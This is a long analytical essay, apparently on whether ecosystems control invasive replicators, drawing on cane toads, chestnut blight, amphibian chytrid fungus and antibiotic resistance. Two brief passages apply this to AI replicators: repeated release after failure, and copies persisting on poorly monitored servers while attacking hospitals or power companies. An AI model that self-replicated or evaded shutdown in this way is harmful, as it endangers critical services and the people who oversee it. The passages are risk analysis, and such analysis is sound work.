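Part of the explanation is spatial sorting, which *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* describes as a spatial analogue of natural selection. Only toads that travel far reach the front, so they breed with each other, and their offspring inherit whatever made them good travellers. This happens every generation, so the front accelerates, even if the fast toads are no better at surviving or breeding than the slow ones.

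*The accelerating anuran* reports that, when filmed hopping along a raceway, toads from the invasion front moved differently than toads from long-occupied areas did. The difference persisted in toads raised under the same conditions in captivity, which suggests that the toads had evolved and were not just responding to their surroundings.

The toads' acceleration leaves people less time to prepare. A place 500 kilometres ahead of the front would have about 50 years' warning at 10 kilometres a year, but about eight at 60. The acceleration doesn't matter much to snakes, because they can't evolve a defence against an animal they have yet to meet.

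Some other changes in the toads help predators. Phillips and Shine cite their earlier finding that toads become smaller and less toxic the longer they have occupied an area.

### Training crocodiles to avoid toads

Crocodiles rarely survive a first encounter with an adult toad, so Ward-Fear and colleagues tried to give them one they could survive. They worked with the Bunuba Rangers, an Indigenous ranger group, in river gorges in north-western Australia that toads had recently reached. They removed the head, organs and poison glands from toad carcasses, injected the remains with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and hung them just above the water. They put out 2,395 of these baits, mostly in trials lasting five nights.

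Crocodiles ate 92% of the toad baits on the first night and 51% on the last. To check whether the crocodiles were just full, the researchers also offered chicken on those two nights. At one isolated pool, the crocodiles ate nearly all of both baits on the first night. On the fifth night, they ate 76% of the chicken but only 26% of the toad.

Whether fewer crocodiles died is more important. Rangers counted carcasses at Danggu, a gorge baited in September and October 2021, and at Roundwater, a small group of unbaited pools nearby.

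| Year | Dead crocodiles at Danggu | Dead crocodiles at Roundwater |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 (0.5% of the population) | no count given |
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | no count given |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, of which 3 died after the baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues calculate that deaths at Danggu fell by 95%, from 30% of the population to 1.5%. The 95% is probably too high, because it compares a whole year with the few weeks left in the 2021 season. Twelve crocodiles died that year, nine of them before the trials ended, and even those nine were far fewer than the deaths in either of the two previous years. Deaths may have started to fall before the baits went out, perhaps because the crocodiles most likely to eat toads were already dead. The comparison with Roundwater supports the idea that the baiting worked, but it is only one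 site, with a few dozen crocodiles at most.

In two gorge sections elsewhere, the team put out baits in the first dry season after toads arrived, and nobody found a dead crocodile after the first round. When the team returned a year later, crocodiles took many of the baits at first, then learned to avoid them faster than before. Some had presumably forgotten the lesson, so Ward-Fear and colleagues recommend repeating the training for several years. They report similar success with yellow-spotted monitors, which they trained by releasing toad eggs, tadpoles and tiny young toads.

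People designed this defence, and it produced in days an effect that black snakes took decades to evolve. Toads advance along a front, which helps because people know roughly where the toads will be next year. Even so, the crocodile trial covered only a few gorges, while the toads have invaded more than a million square kilometres.

### Most introduced species fail

Most introduced species do far less damage than cane toads. The vast majority die out within a few generations, according to *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, and most of the rest have little impact. This is perhaps the best evidence for the view that new replicators are usually harmless.

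Ecologists often use the "tens rule" to summarise how often introduced species become invasive, meaning that they spread widely or cause harm. Under this rule, about one in ten introduced species establishes a lasting population, and about one in ten of those becomes invasive, or about one in a hundred of all introduced species.

Later work has mostly found higher rates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that about half of introduced vertebrates established themselves and about half of those spread, or about one in four overall. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* (2026) cites a later review that found no empirical support for the tens rule and proposed a rate of 25% for plants and invertebrates. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global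 ecosystems*, found in a database of 9,501 established plants that more become invasive than the rule implies. These rates may be somewhat too high, because people tend to record an introduction only when it succeeds.

Many species that look harmless have also had little time to spread. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, examined 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii. Only 5.3% had established themselves in the wild, but 31% of those introduced more than 80 years earlier had done so. Time may not explain the whole difference, because earlier gardeners may have favoured hardier plants. Still, *The impacts of biological invasions*, a review from 2025, cites an analysis of 197 introduced plants that took between 3 and 140 years to become markedly invasive.

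A failed introduction is rarely evidence that an ecosystem adapted. Many newcomers fail because too few individuals arrived or because the climate didn't suit them. Others fail because local predators or competitors can already deal with them. This protects the ecosystem, but the protection existed before the newcomer arrived, and it doesn't help against species that survive it.

### How often invaders collapse unaided

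Some invaders multiply and then crash, a pattern ecologists call boom and bust. If most invaders did this, it would often be reasonable to wait for them to decline, but Simberloff and Gibbons (2004) concluded that spontaneous crashes are "a minor phenomenon in invasion biology". In *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, they looked for populations that had fallen by at least 90% in less than 30 years, and found that this happens occasionally. The giant African snail and Canadian pondweed seem to crash repeatedly. The causes of crashes are often unclear, though in several cases a competitor that arrived later was probably responsible.

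Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues (2017), in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, found 56 papers that described a boom-bust pattern. Only 16 of them (29%) demonstrated a cause. The best-documented cause was deliberate control by people, which can't show that invaders collapse unaided. About two in five of the studies lasted ten years or less, which is too short to tell a lasting collapse from a few bad years.

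The usual way of measuring a crash also exaggerates it. Researchers compare the highest count with the lowest later count. Suppose yearly counts are 100, 130, 80, 110, 60 and 105. By this method the population has crashed by 54%, from 130 to 60, although the last count is higher than the first. When Strayer and colleagues tried the method on simulated populations, they often found a crash where none existed.

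Researchers disagree about how common real collapses are. Several of the same researchers argue in *Can we trust that they will bust?* (von Schmalensee, Jarić and colleagues, 2017) that collapses must be rather rare, since 56 papers is very few for the thousands of invasive populations worldwide. That inference is weak, because few of those populations are monitored for decades. Strayer and colleagues cite a study that found severe collapses were frequent among introduced birds, and ecologists have seen declines in nearly all of the major invasive ants.

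#### When enemies catch up but the invader stays

An invader often leaves its predators and diseases behind, which helps it boom. Local enemies may then learn or evolve to attack it, and enemies from its original range may arrive later. Strayer and colleagues cite studies in which introduced plants gradually accumulated harmful soil organisms and diseases, and one in which new diseases suppressed an invasive plant. But ecologists still disagree about how much of their early advantage invaders lose.

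Zebra mussels in New York's Hudson River show that an invader may not decline even after it acquires enemies. During the first 20 years of the invasion, the share of mussels that died each year rose from 46% to more than 99%, partly because native blue crabs ate more of them. The number of mussels did not fall, because enough young mussels settled each year to replace nearly all the adults. The crabs may still have helped, since the mussels became smaller and had less effect on the river's plankton.

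The collapse of one invader can also make room for another. Quagga mussels have displaced zebra mussels in much of the Great Lakes, where the combined mussel population and its effects on the ecosystem are now much larger than before. The effects of invaders also don't always fade with time. *Divergent temporal responses of native macroinvertebrate communities* (Soto, 2024) found that invaders' effects on native invertebrates in European fresh waters were often benign for the first five years and mostly negative afterwards.

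Simberloff and Gibbons also warn that an invader may do lasting damage before its population crashes. The most serious damage is extinction. The 2023 assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity science, found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. It estimated that invasions cost more than $423 billion in 2019.

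### Do ecosystems "reliably" catch up?

"Reliably" is too strong a word for the claim that matters here, that ecosystems control successful invaders before they do serious and permanent harm. This sometimes happens, but nobody has shown that it is the normal outcome, and the IPBES figures include many cases where it didn't. The word is defensible if the claim is only that most new arrivals fail.

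Even a high failure rate offers limited protection when there are many attempts. If each introduction has a probability p of producing a harmful invader, and the introductions are independent, the chance that at least one of n introductions does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Under the tens rule, each introduced species has a 1% chance of becoming a harmful invader, so a hundred introductions give a 63% chance of at least one. If the chance per species is 25%, ten introductions give a 94% chance of at least one. Hawaii alone gains about 17 to 20 new species a year.

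The same arithmetic would apply to AI replicators if many people released them. Most would probably fail, as most introduced species do. But the developer of a failed AI replicator can work out what went wrong, fix it and release it again, while a species that dies out on a new island has no such chance to be corrected. The chance of success would then rise with each attempt, so past failures would be a poor guide to later attempts.

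## Fungal diseases of chestnuts and amphibians

Australian rabbits and black snakes evolved defences because enough of them survived to breed. American chestnuts and many species of frog fared worse against two fungi that trade carried around the world. More than 120 years after chestnut blight appeared in New York, wild American chestnuts still have no effective defence. Some frogs became more resistant to their fungus, but by then dozens of other amphibian species had probably died out.

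### How blight killed four billion trees

American chestnuts once grew across more than 800,000 square kilometres of eastern North America. In some areas they made up to 45% of the forest canopy, according to *Comparison of the transcriptomes of American chestnut (Castanea dentata) and Chinese chestnut*. The blight fungus arrived on chestnut seedlings from Japan in the late nineteenth century, and people first identified the disease at the Bronx Zoo in 1904. It killed some four billion trees in about 50 years (*Cyto-molecular characterization of rDNA and chromatin composition in the NOR-associated satellite*). The disaster led the United States to pass the Plant Quarantine Act in 1912, which may have kept out other diseases but came too late to save the chestnut.

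The fungus enters through wounds in the bark and kills the living tissue underneath. Once the dead patch, or canker, circles the trunk, everything above it dies. The roots usually survive and send up new shoots, which grow for some years until blight kills them too. Wild American chestnuts now survive mainly as these shoots, according to *Transcriptome analysis reveals key genes involved in the resistance to Cryphonectria parasitica*.

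### Why the trees did not evolve resistance

One reason is that chestnuts reproduce slowly. A tree in the open may flower within about ten years, but one in a shaded forest can take decades. If a generation lasts 20 years, the trees had only two or three generations before nearly all the mature ones were dead. Suppose one chestnut in 1,000 had been resistant at first, and the ratio of resistant trees to others had grown fivefold each generation, as in the earlier rabbit example. After three generations, only about one tree in nine would have been resistant. The fungus, meanwhile, can reproduce many times in the life of a single tree.

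The bigger problem is that most of the trees stopped reproducing. Shoots from old roots usually die before they produce nuts. A chestnut also needs pollen from another chestnut, so a lone survivor leaves no offspring even if it flowers. Each new shoot has the same genes as the tree it grew from, so an old root can send up shoots for a century without adding any genetic variation for natural selection to act on.

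Resistance to blight also seems to require many genes. *Mapping QTLs for blight resistance and morpho-phenological traits in inter-species hybrid families* traced the resistance of Chinese chestnuts to 31 regions of DNA on 12 chromosomes. So a single mutation probably would not have saved an American tree. Rabbits' resistance to myxoma also depends on many genes, but the rabbits already carried most of the useful variants when the virus arrived.

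### The virus that helped in Europe

Blight reached Italy by 1938 and spread through much of southern Europe. In the early 1950s, an Italian plant pathologist noticed that some infected trees were recovering. Researchers later found that the fungus on these trees was infected with a virus that weakens it. The weakened fungus mostly stays in the outer bark, and the tree can heal around it. The virus spread naturally through many European chestnut forests and orchards, and people also spread it by treating cankers with infected fungus. Many trees recovered without having evolved any resistance, because the virus, a second replicator, was holding back the fungus.

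American researchers have tried the same treatment since the 1970s. It often heals treated cankers, but the virus has rarely spread far enough to save a forest. Some chestnut stands in Michigan, outside the tree's main native range, are an exception.

The virus cannot survive for long outside the fungus. It passes from one strain to another mainly when the two touch and fuse, and they fuse reliably only if they have matching versions of certain genes. Six such genes with two versions each would give 2^6 = 64 possible types.

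Suppose a strain that carries the virus touches ten other strains before it dies. If a forest has five equally common types, about two of those ten will match, so the virus has a reproduction number of 2 and spreads. If all 64 types are equally common, only about 0.16 will match on average, and the virus dies out. In reality some types are much more common than others, and the virus sometimes passes between strains that don't match. But the fungus generally has more types in America than in Europe, which is one of the main explanations for the difference.

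Sexual reproduction in the fungus further hinders the virus, because it shuffles the fungus's genes into new types and produces virus-free spores. American chestnuts are also more susceptible than European ones, so a canker may kill the tree before the virus reaches it. Researchers still disagree about how much each of these factors matters. Europe's recovery nevertheless shows that a defence against the same fungus can work well on one continent and mostly fail on another.

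### A century of breeding, and an engineered tree

People have been trying to design a defence for about a century. Breeders in the United States began crossing American chestnuts with resistant Asian species in the 1920s and gave up in the 1960s, according to *Forest genomics*. None of the hybrids combined resistance with the American tree's growth and good timber (*European and American chestnuts*).

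In 1989, the American Chestnut Foundation began a new breeding programme that repeatedly crossed Chinese-American hybrids with pure American trees and kept the offspring that resisted blight. Each cross halves the average share of Chinese ancestry, so after three crosses the descendants of a first-generation hybrid are about 94% American. The breeders assumed that a few genes provide most of the resistance.

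That assumption matters because a seedling has only a 50% chance of inheriting each Chinese gene variant from its hybrid parent. If resistance needs three variants, one seedling in eight inherits them all, and breeders can find it. If it needs 30, inherited independently, only about one in a billion does. The odds of getting a useful tree are better than that, because variants on the same chromosome are often inherited together and partial resistance still helps. But *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations* (Westbrook, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that resistance declined as American ancestry increased, which implies that many genes are involved. The paper also presents models that predict a tree's resistance from its DNA, so that breeders can choose parents faster.

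Genetic engineers have tried to avoid this trade-off. The State University of New York's forestry college gave American chestnuts a wheat gene for an enzyme that breaks down the oxalic acid the fungus uses to kill bark. The college applied in January 2020 for permission to release the tree without restrictions and revised its application in August 2024, according to the Breakthrough Institute (2026), which supports the project. On 27 August 2026 the US Department of Agriculture stopped regulating the tree, called Darling 54. Its inspection service concluded that the tree is unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than an unmodified one (*USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*, 2026).

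The public still can't obtain the trees because the Environmental Protection Agency has to complete a separate review. The agency has never reviewed a wild tree before, according to SUNY ESF (2026).

Darling 54's future performance is also uncertain. For several years its developers thought they were studying a different line, Darling 58. CBAN (2025), a Canadian group that campaigns against genetically engineered crops and opposes the tree, argues that a mistake that went unnoticed for so long calls for more testing. It adds that the American Chestnut Foundation, once a partner in the project, reported performance problems in 2023 and asked the college to withdraw its application. CBAN's concern about testing is reasonable, because a chestnut can live for centuries and a few years of trials can't show whether its tolerance will last that long against an evolving fungus.

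Even if the tree works, people will still have to plant it and wait for it to mature. By the damage-time test, the response is already more than 70 years late for the forests the blight destroyed.

### A fungus that spread among amphibians

Chytridiomycosis is a skin disease of amphibians caused by either of two related fungi. Nearly all known population declines involve one, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd). It lives in keratin, the tough protein in an adult frog's skin. In fatal cases, the skin can no longer regulate the body's salt balance, and the heart stops. Tadpoles have keratin only around their mouths, so they can usually carry the fungus without dying, but become vulnerable as they turn into frogs.

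Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) made the best-known estimate of the damage in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*. They combined published research with the judgement of amphibian specialists and concluded that the disease had contributed to declines in at least 501 amphibian species, about 6.5% of those known. Ninety of these declining species were extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had declined by more than 90%.

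Scheele and his coauthors had data on recent trends for 292 of the surviving species. Sixty of these, about one in five, showed early signs of recovery, usually small increases in particular populations. A species that had declined by more than 90% typically had less than a one in ten chance of recovering.

Generation time seems to have mattered here too. Larger species declined more severely, which Scheele and colleagues attribute partly to slower maturation. Amphibians that take longer to start breeding replace their losses more slowly and have fewer generations in which to evolve.

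People could not design a defence in time because they didn't know what was killing the amphibians. The declines peaked in the 1980s, but researchers didn't discover Bd until 1998. *Witnessing extinction in real time* describes a biologist's return in December 1996 to a protected site in Central America where the weather and habitat seemed perfect for frogs. Many of the frogs died in the researchers' hands, and over the next few weeks the team found dozens more dead or dying. Even now that biologists know the cause, no treatment has proved widely effective in the wild.

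### The dispute over 501 species

Lambert and colleagues (2020) argued in a comment in *Science* that the evidence did not support most of these numbers. The original study had scored each species on the strength of the evidence that the disease caused its decline. When Lambert's team tried to reproduce the scores from the published data, more than half changed, and many species dropped from "multiple lines of evidence" to "expert opinion only". About 22% of the relevant cells in the data table were blank or unclear. For 21 species, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion that contained no relevant evidence.

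Scheele and his colleagues stood by the figure of 501 in their *Response to Comment* (2020). They said the critics had looked at only four columns of the table, whereas the scores drew on 454 references and on specialists' knowledge. They also defended using papers that blame other causes, on the grounds that many were written before the fungus was discovered. A 1989 paper, for example, noted that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, and later research showed that chytridiomycosis had contributed.

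The reply gives good reasons why a score might be right even when the table doesn't support it. But others still can't easily check the scores, so 501 is best treated as an informed estimate. Lambert and colleagues themselves call the harm to amphibians irrefutable. Even if half of the 90 extinctions had other causes, the fungus would still have helped wipe out 45 species.

Some species on the list may still be alive. One Costa Rican frog disappeared in the late 1990s, around the time Bd arrived, and conservationists listed it as possibly extinct. Six years after it disappeared, people found it again at a few sites, where it was breeding in large numbers despite the fungus (*Moving Beyond the Host*).

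### Frogs that recovered while the fungus stayed deadly

The clearest evidence about how amphibians recover comes from Panama, where the disease struck three well-studied sites between 2004 and 2007. *Shifts in disease dynamics in a tropical amphibian assemblage* (Voyles, Woodhams and colleagues, 2018) reports on 12 riverside species that the disease had nearly or apparently eliminated there, nine of which were recovering. Recovery was less common across all the species that had declined, with only about 20% of them coming back at one of the sites.

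As with myxoma virus, researchers had frozen samples from the original outbreak, so they could check whether the fungus had become milder. They infected harlequin frogs with three strains from 2004 and three from 2012 and 2013. Every exposed frog died within 48 days, and the old and new strains were about equally deadly. The strains also grew equally fast, suppressed frogs' immune cells to a similar degree and showed no consistent genetic differences.

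The frogs' defences, on the other hand, seemed to have improved. Skin secretions collected after the outbreaks slowed the fungus more than secretions collected before them. Secretions from wild harlequin frogs were also much more effective than those from captive frogs in breeding programmes that began before the fungus arrived. This evidence is weaker than the tests on the fungus, because some samples came from different places and captivity may itself affect a frog's skin. Voyles and colleagues therefore say only that better defences may explain the recovery. They also consider whether frogs moved in from lower ground, but some recovering species have no lowland populations.

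Recovery can vary even within a species. Midwife toads in the western Pyrenees declined heavily after Bd arrived. Nineteen years later, three of the four remaining populations were stable, while the fourth still suffered mass deaths. Jervis, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Early maturation of host antimicrobial peptide defences is associated with host–pathogen coexistence*, found that young toads in the stable populations had a greater variety of protective substances in their skin, several of which slowed the fungus in the laboratory. But the study had only one struggling population for comparison, so other differences between the lakes are hard to rule out as the cause.

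#### Restocking Californian lakes

The Sierra Nevada yellow-legged frog has disappeared from more than 90% of its historical range in California. Introduced trout caused the first losses, and the fungus Bd then wiped out most of the populations it reached. A few populations survived and began to grow again. Even in the laboratory, frogs from these populations become less heavily infected than frogs from places the fungus has not reached.

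In *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery*, Knapp, Wilber and colleagues (2024) describe how they used frogs from three recovering populations in Yosemite National Park to restock 12 sites where the species was absent. Between 2006 and 2020 they moved 24 groups, typically of about 30 adults. The frogs bred at nine of the sites, where their offspring survived to adulthood. Earlier attempts to restock infected sites with frogs that had never been exposed to the fungus had consistently failed, so these reintroductions probably succeeded because the frogs were resistant.

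A population model suggested that about half of the 12 new populations would probably last 50 years. Knapp and his coauthors describe these populations' risk of extinction as low, but their cut-off was a 50% chance, which most people would consider high. Young frogs also remain very vulnerable just after they lose their tails.

It isn't clear why the donor populations are resistant. They may have evolved resistance, individual frogs may have acquired immunity, or these populations may always have been different. Mountains and trout had kept the frogs from spreading to the empty lakes by themselves, so people had to find the resistant survivors and carry them there, decades after the fungus arrived. Knapp and colleagues expect recovery across the species' range to take many more decades. Moving frogs is possible only because some survived, so it can't help species that have already died out.

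### Why a parasite with several hosts can exterminate one

Boudry is right that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, if "rarely" refers to the share of host species that die out. Researchers have found Bd in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species tested, according to *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*. Ninety extinctions would be about 7% of those, and the true share is probably lower because most amphibian species remain untested. But a low extinction rate is not very reassuring when a parasite has more than a thousand host species.

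A parasite that infects only one species tends to die out before it has killed every host. Suppose a fungus that kills every frog it infects, and cannot live anywhere else, enters a population of 10,000 frogs. At first each infected frog infects four others, but this number falls as frogs become scarcer. Once fewer than 2,500 uninfected frogs are left, each infected frog infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak starts to shrink. It still kills many more frogs as it fades, and in the standard epidemic model about 200 escape infection. The fungus then dies out, and the survivors can breed.

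Now suppose that a second species carries the fungus without becoming ill. It keeps infecting the 200 survivors, however few are left, even if the frogs hardly infect each other. If their number halves each year, even counting births, the last one dies within about eight years. The fungus also gains little from becoming milder towards a host it doesn't need, which fits the finding that it stayed just as deadly in Panama.

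Bd has several such refuges. *Living with the enemy* notes that it can persist in the environment, in amphibians that are not declining, and in hosts that are not amphibians. On the Caribbean islands of Dominica and Montserrat, small robber frogs act as a reservoir (Hudson, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019, *Reservoir frogs*), while a much larger frog called the mountain chicken has nearly disappeared. Chestnut blight can also live on dead chestnut bark and on some oaks, usually without killing the oaks. The American chestnut has avoided extinction largely because its roots survive.

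The same mechanism could also explain how human hunters exterminated large animals, an exception that Boudry sets aside. He stresses the hunters' intelligence, but they could also live on other prey once mammoths became rare. Cats can switch prey too, and Scheele and colleagues cite an estimate that cats threaten about 430 species. A predator evidently does not need human intelligence to endanger its prey if it has something else to eat.

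An AI replicator that could run on many kinds of computer would not depend on any one of them. Poorly monitored servers could act like the tolerant frogs, hosting copies that keep attacking hospitals or power companies even after most of those organisations have shut down. A large AI model needs powerful hardware, so it would have fewer such refuges than a simple computer worm. Hospitals could install a defence, but would have to maintain it for as long as copies survived elsewhere.

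## Antibiotics and resistant bacteria

The history of antibiotics supports opposite conclusions, depending on which side is treated as the ecosystem. Doctors have treated serious infections with antibiotics since the 1940s, and for each class of antibiotic, some disease-causing bacteria are now resistant. If the drugs are the new threat and the bacteria are the ecosystem, then the ecosystem adapted successfully. But if the bacteria are the replicators and medicine is the defender, the same events show one defence after another losing its effect.

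The second reading is closer to the worry about AI. Bacteria copy themselves and evolve, but an antibiotic does neither, so it is a poor model of a runaway replicator. The designed defences for chestnuts and frogs came too late or reached only a few places. Antibiotics worked extremely well from the start, but bacteria then evolved resistance to them.

### How bacteria become resistant

In good conditions, some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so one can become a billion in about ten hours. Suppose one division in 100 million produces a mutant that resists a particular drug. Growing to a billion takes about a billion divisions, so about ten such mutations will occur before anyone gives the drug. If the drug kills all the other bacteria, ten survivors can multiply back to a billion in about nine hours. Bacteria grow more slowly inside a patient, and the immune system can often destroy a few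 survivors, which is one reason antibiotics usually work.

*Antibiotic Resistance Threats in the United States* (CDC, 2019), a report by the US public health agency, describes the main ways bacteria resist antibiotics. Some bacteria make enzymes that break the drug down, and others pump it out or let less of it in. In others, the part of the cell that the drug attacks has changed shape, or the cell no longer needs that part.

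Unlike rabbits and chestnuts, which can pass useful genes only to their offspring, bacteria can also pass them to their neighbours, even those of another species. The gene often travels on a plasmid, a small circle of DNA that can move between cells when they connect. Viruses that infect bacteria can also carry genes from one bacterium to another, and some bacteria pick up DNA that other cells have released. A single plasmid can carry resistance to several drugs, so a bacterium that has never been exposed to any of them can become resistant to all of them in one step.

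*Proteomic Insights into Bacterial Responses to Antibiotics* describes gene transfer as more important than new mutations in the species that cause many resistant hospital infections. *De novo acquisition of antibiotic resistance in six species of bacteria* (2025) cautions that researchers may underestimate the importance of new mutations, because nobody had studied them systematically across a range of species.

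### Resistance genes are older than medicine

Many resistance genes existed long before doctors used antibiotics. Most of these drugs derive from substances that soil microbes make, so microbes have been exposed to them in the soil for a very long time. *Revealing antibiotic resistance's ancient roots* dates the origin of enzymes that break down penicillin and related drugs to more than two billion years ago. Researchers have recovered resistance genes from Arctic sediments that had been frozen for 30,000 years. These included genes against penicillin-type drugs and tetracycline, and a complete set against vancomycin that closely resembles the modern set.

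Yet few disease-causing bacteria had these genes before antibiotics were used in medicine. *Functional Characterization of Bacteria Isolated from Ancient Arctic Soil* notes that resistance was uncommon in samples of *Salmonella*, *Klebsiella* and *Escherichia* from that time. The genes existed in the wider ecosystem, and heavy use of antibiotics then favoured any disease-causing bacteria that acquired them.

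The same Arctic study found that soil bacteria from at least 5,000 years ago already had genes that protect against amikacin, a partly synthetic antibiotic that doesn't occur in nature. *ESKAPE pathogens rapidly develop resistance against antibiotics in development in vitro* (2025) tested 13 antibiotics that were either introduced after 2017 or still in development. Four species of dangerous hospital bacteria developed medically significant resistance in the laboratory within 60 days of exposure. Some of the mutations already existed in natural populations, and transferable resistance genes were common in soil, human guts and samples from patients. But certain strains had more difficulty adapting to certain drugs, which suggests that narrowly targeted antibiotics might stay effective longer.

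### Bacteria on a giant plate

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed bacteria as they became resistant. They filled a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide with jelly and divided it into bands. The outermost bands contained no antibiotic, and the dose increased with each band further in. In the trimethoprim version, the first dose was three times the amount that normally stops *E. coli* from growing, and the dose then rose tenfold with each band, up to 3,000 times that amount.

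The researchers placed *E. coli* in the drug-free bands at the edges. The bacteria spread until they reached a dose they couldn't tolerate. Eventually a resistant mutant appeared at the boundary, and its descendants fanned out across the next band and stopped at the one after that. This repeated until the bacteria reached the highest dose of trimethoprim, after 10 days. On a similar plate with ciprofloxacin, where the top dose was 20,000 times what the original bacteria could tolerate, they took 12 days. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later experiment with ampicillin, in which they took nine days.

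The most resistant bacteria did not always lead the advance. Some mutants behind the front could tolerate more of the drug than the bacteria at the front, but their neighbours blocked their way and had used up the food. When the researchers moved several of these mutants ahead of the front, the mutants grew where the bacteria at the front could not. Baym and colleagues also found lineages that mutated much faster than the rest because of a damaged error-correction gene, but these reached the highest dose at roughly the same time as the others.

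A second set of plates tested whether the intermediate bands mattered. When bacteria had to go straight from no drug to a very high dose, they failed. Partly resistant mutants appeared near the boundary, where some of the drug had spread into the clean jelly, but got no further. With a suitable intermediate band, the bacteria crossed, because partly resistant mutants could multiply there until one acquired a further mutation. An intermediate dose that was too high slowed or prevented the crossing.

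These experiments excluded gene transfer from other species, which may be the most important route to resistance in hospitals. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, which used a smaller version of the plate, notes that its single laboratory strain could adapt only by mutation. Bacteria that can acquire a ready-made resistance gene might not need the intermediate band.

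### Resistance takes days, new drugs take a decade

The table shows the year each of six antibiotics was released and the year researchers first identified an important type of resistance to it, as listed by the CDC.

| Antibiotic | Released | Resistance identified | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1941 | 1942 | 1 |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | 1988 | 30 |
| Methicillin | 1960 | 1960 | less than 1 |
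| Imipenem | 1985 | 1996 | 11 |
| Daptomycin | 2003 | 2004 | 1 |
| Ceftazidime-avibactam | 2015 | 2015 | less than 1 |

Developing a new antibiotic commonly takes ten years or more. Human trials alone can take over six, and only about one in five infectious-disease drugs that enter trials wins approval in the United States. For four of the six drugs in the table, resistance appeared within about a year, so a company that started developing a replacement at the first sign of resistance would have needed many more years to finish it.

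This comparison makes the defenders' position look somewhat worse than it is. A drug can remain useful after the first resistant sample is found. Penicillin resistance appeared in *Staphylococcus aureus* in 1942, but CDC dates it in *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, to 1967. Companies can also develop many drugs at once. If 20 were always in development and each took ten years, two would be finished every year.

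But there are few projects. No major new class of antibiotic for common and deadly Gram-negative infections won approval between 1962 and 2000. Gram-negative bacteria, which include *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, have an extra outer membrane that keeps many drugs out. According to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*, the World Health Organization (WHO) counted 97 antibacterial products in human trials in 2023 and 90 in 2025. Of those 90, 15 are innovative and only five target the resistant bacteria that WHO considers most critical, according to ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists. If one in five succeeded, those five would yield one new drug, though the odds are better for any that have already passed early trials.

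Yvan Hutin, who directs WHO's work on resistance, told Pharmaceutical Technology that the new antibiotics of recent years are "unfortunately not sufficient to catch up". The reasons are partly scientific and partly commercial. Doctors keep the best new antibiotics in reserve so that they stay effective, which means these drugs sell poorly. CDC reports that 78% of major drug companies have cut back or abandoned antibiotic research since 1990.

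### What resistance costs

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, gives the most detailed estimate of deaths. It attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistance, meaning deaths that would not have occurred if drugs had still worked against the same infections. The count rises to 4.71 million if it includes all deaths that would not have occurred without the resistant infections. The study forecasts that deaths attributable to resistance will rise to 1.91 million a year by 2050 and total 39.1 million between 2025 and 2050.

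Most of that rise reflects a larger and older population. If the age structure stayed the same, the forecast death rate would fall slightly, from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050.

Something similar happened between 1990 and 2019, when yearly deaths on the broader count barely changed. Growing resistance in the bacteria concerned would by itself have added 675,000 deaths a year, and population growth and ageing another 2.5 million. But better prevention and treatment of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, would by itself have cut the number by 3.1 million. So medicine has limited the damage even as individual drugs failed, partly by preventing infections that would have needed them.

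The latest surveillance data are mostly discouraging. About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics in 2023, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). The number of countries reporting a plan against resistance rose from 79 in 2017 to 173 in 2026, but only 22% of countries report having both funded and fully implemented theirs.

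The European Union aims to cut resistant *Klebsiella* infections to 5% below their 2019 level, but by 2025 they had risen by an estimated 72%, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). Resistant *E. coli* infections rose by more than 16%, against a target of a 10% fall. But bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter*, another hospital bacterium, have almost halved since their pandemic peak in 2021.

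### Does imperfect control select for escape?

Antibiotics are probably the best-documented test of the claim by Müller and his coauthors that imperfect control selects for escape. The record mostly supports that claim, but it also shows that the effect depends on the kind of control and that escape doesn't always lead to a large outbreak.

A control measure selects for variants that escape it only if it affects some variants more than others. Antibiotics select strongly for resistance because they kill susceptible bacteria and spare resistant ones. Hand-washing and isolating patients are also imperfect, but they stop both kinds about equally well, so they give resistant bacteria little advantage.

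This may help explain why several resistant infections became less common in American hospitals between 2012 and 2017. The CDC estimates that cases of methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) fell from 401,000 to 323,700 a year, and cases of vancomycin-resistant *Enterococcus* from 84,800 to 54,500. But over the same period, cases of gut bacteria with enzymes that destroy many penicillin-type drugs rose from 131,900 to 197,400.

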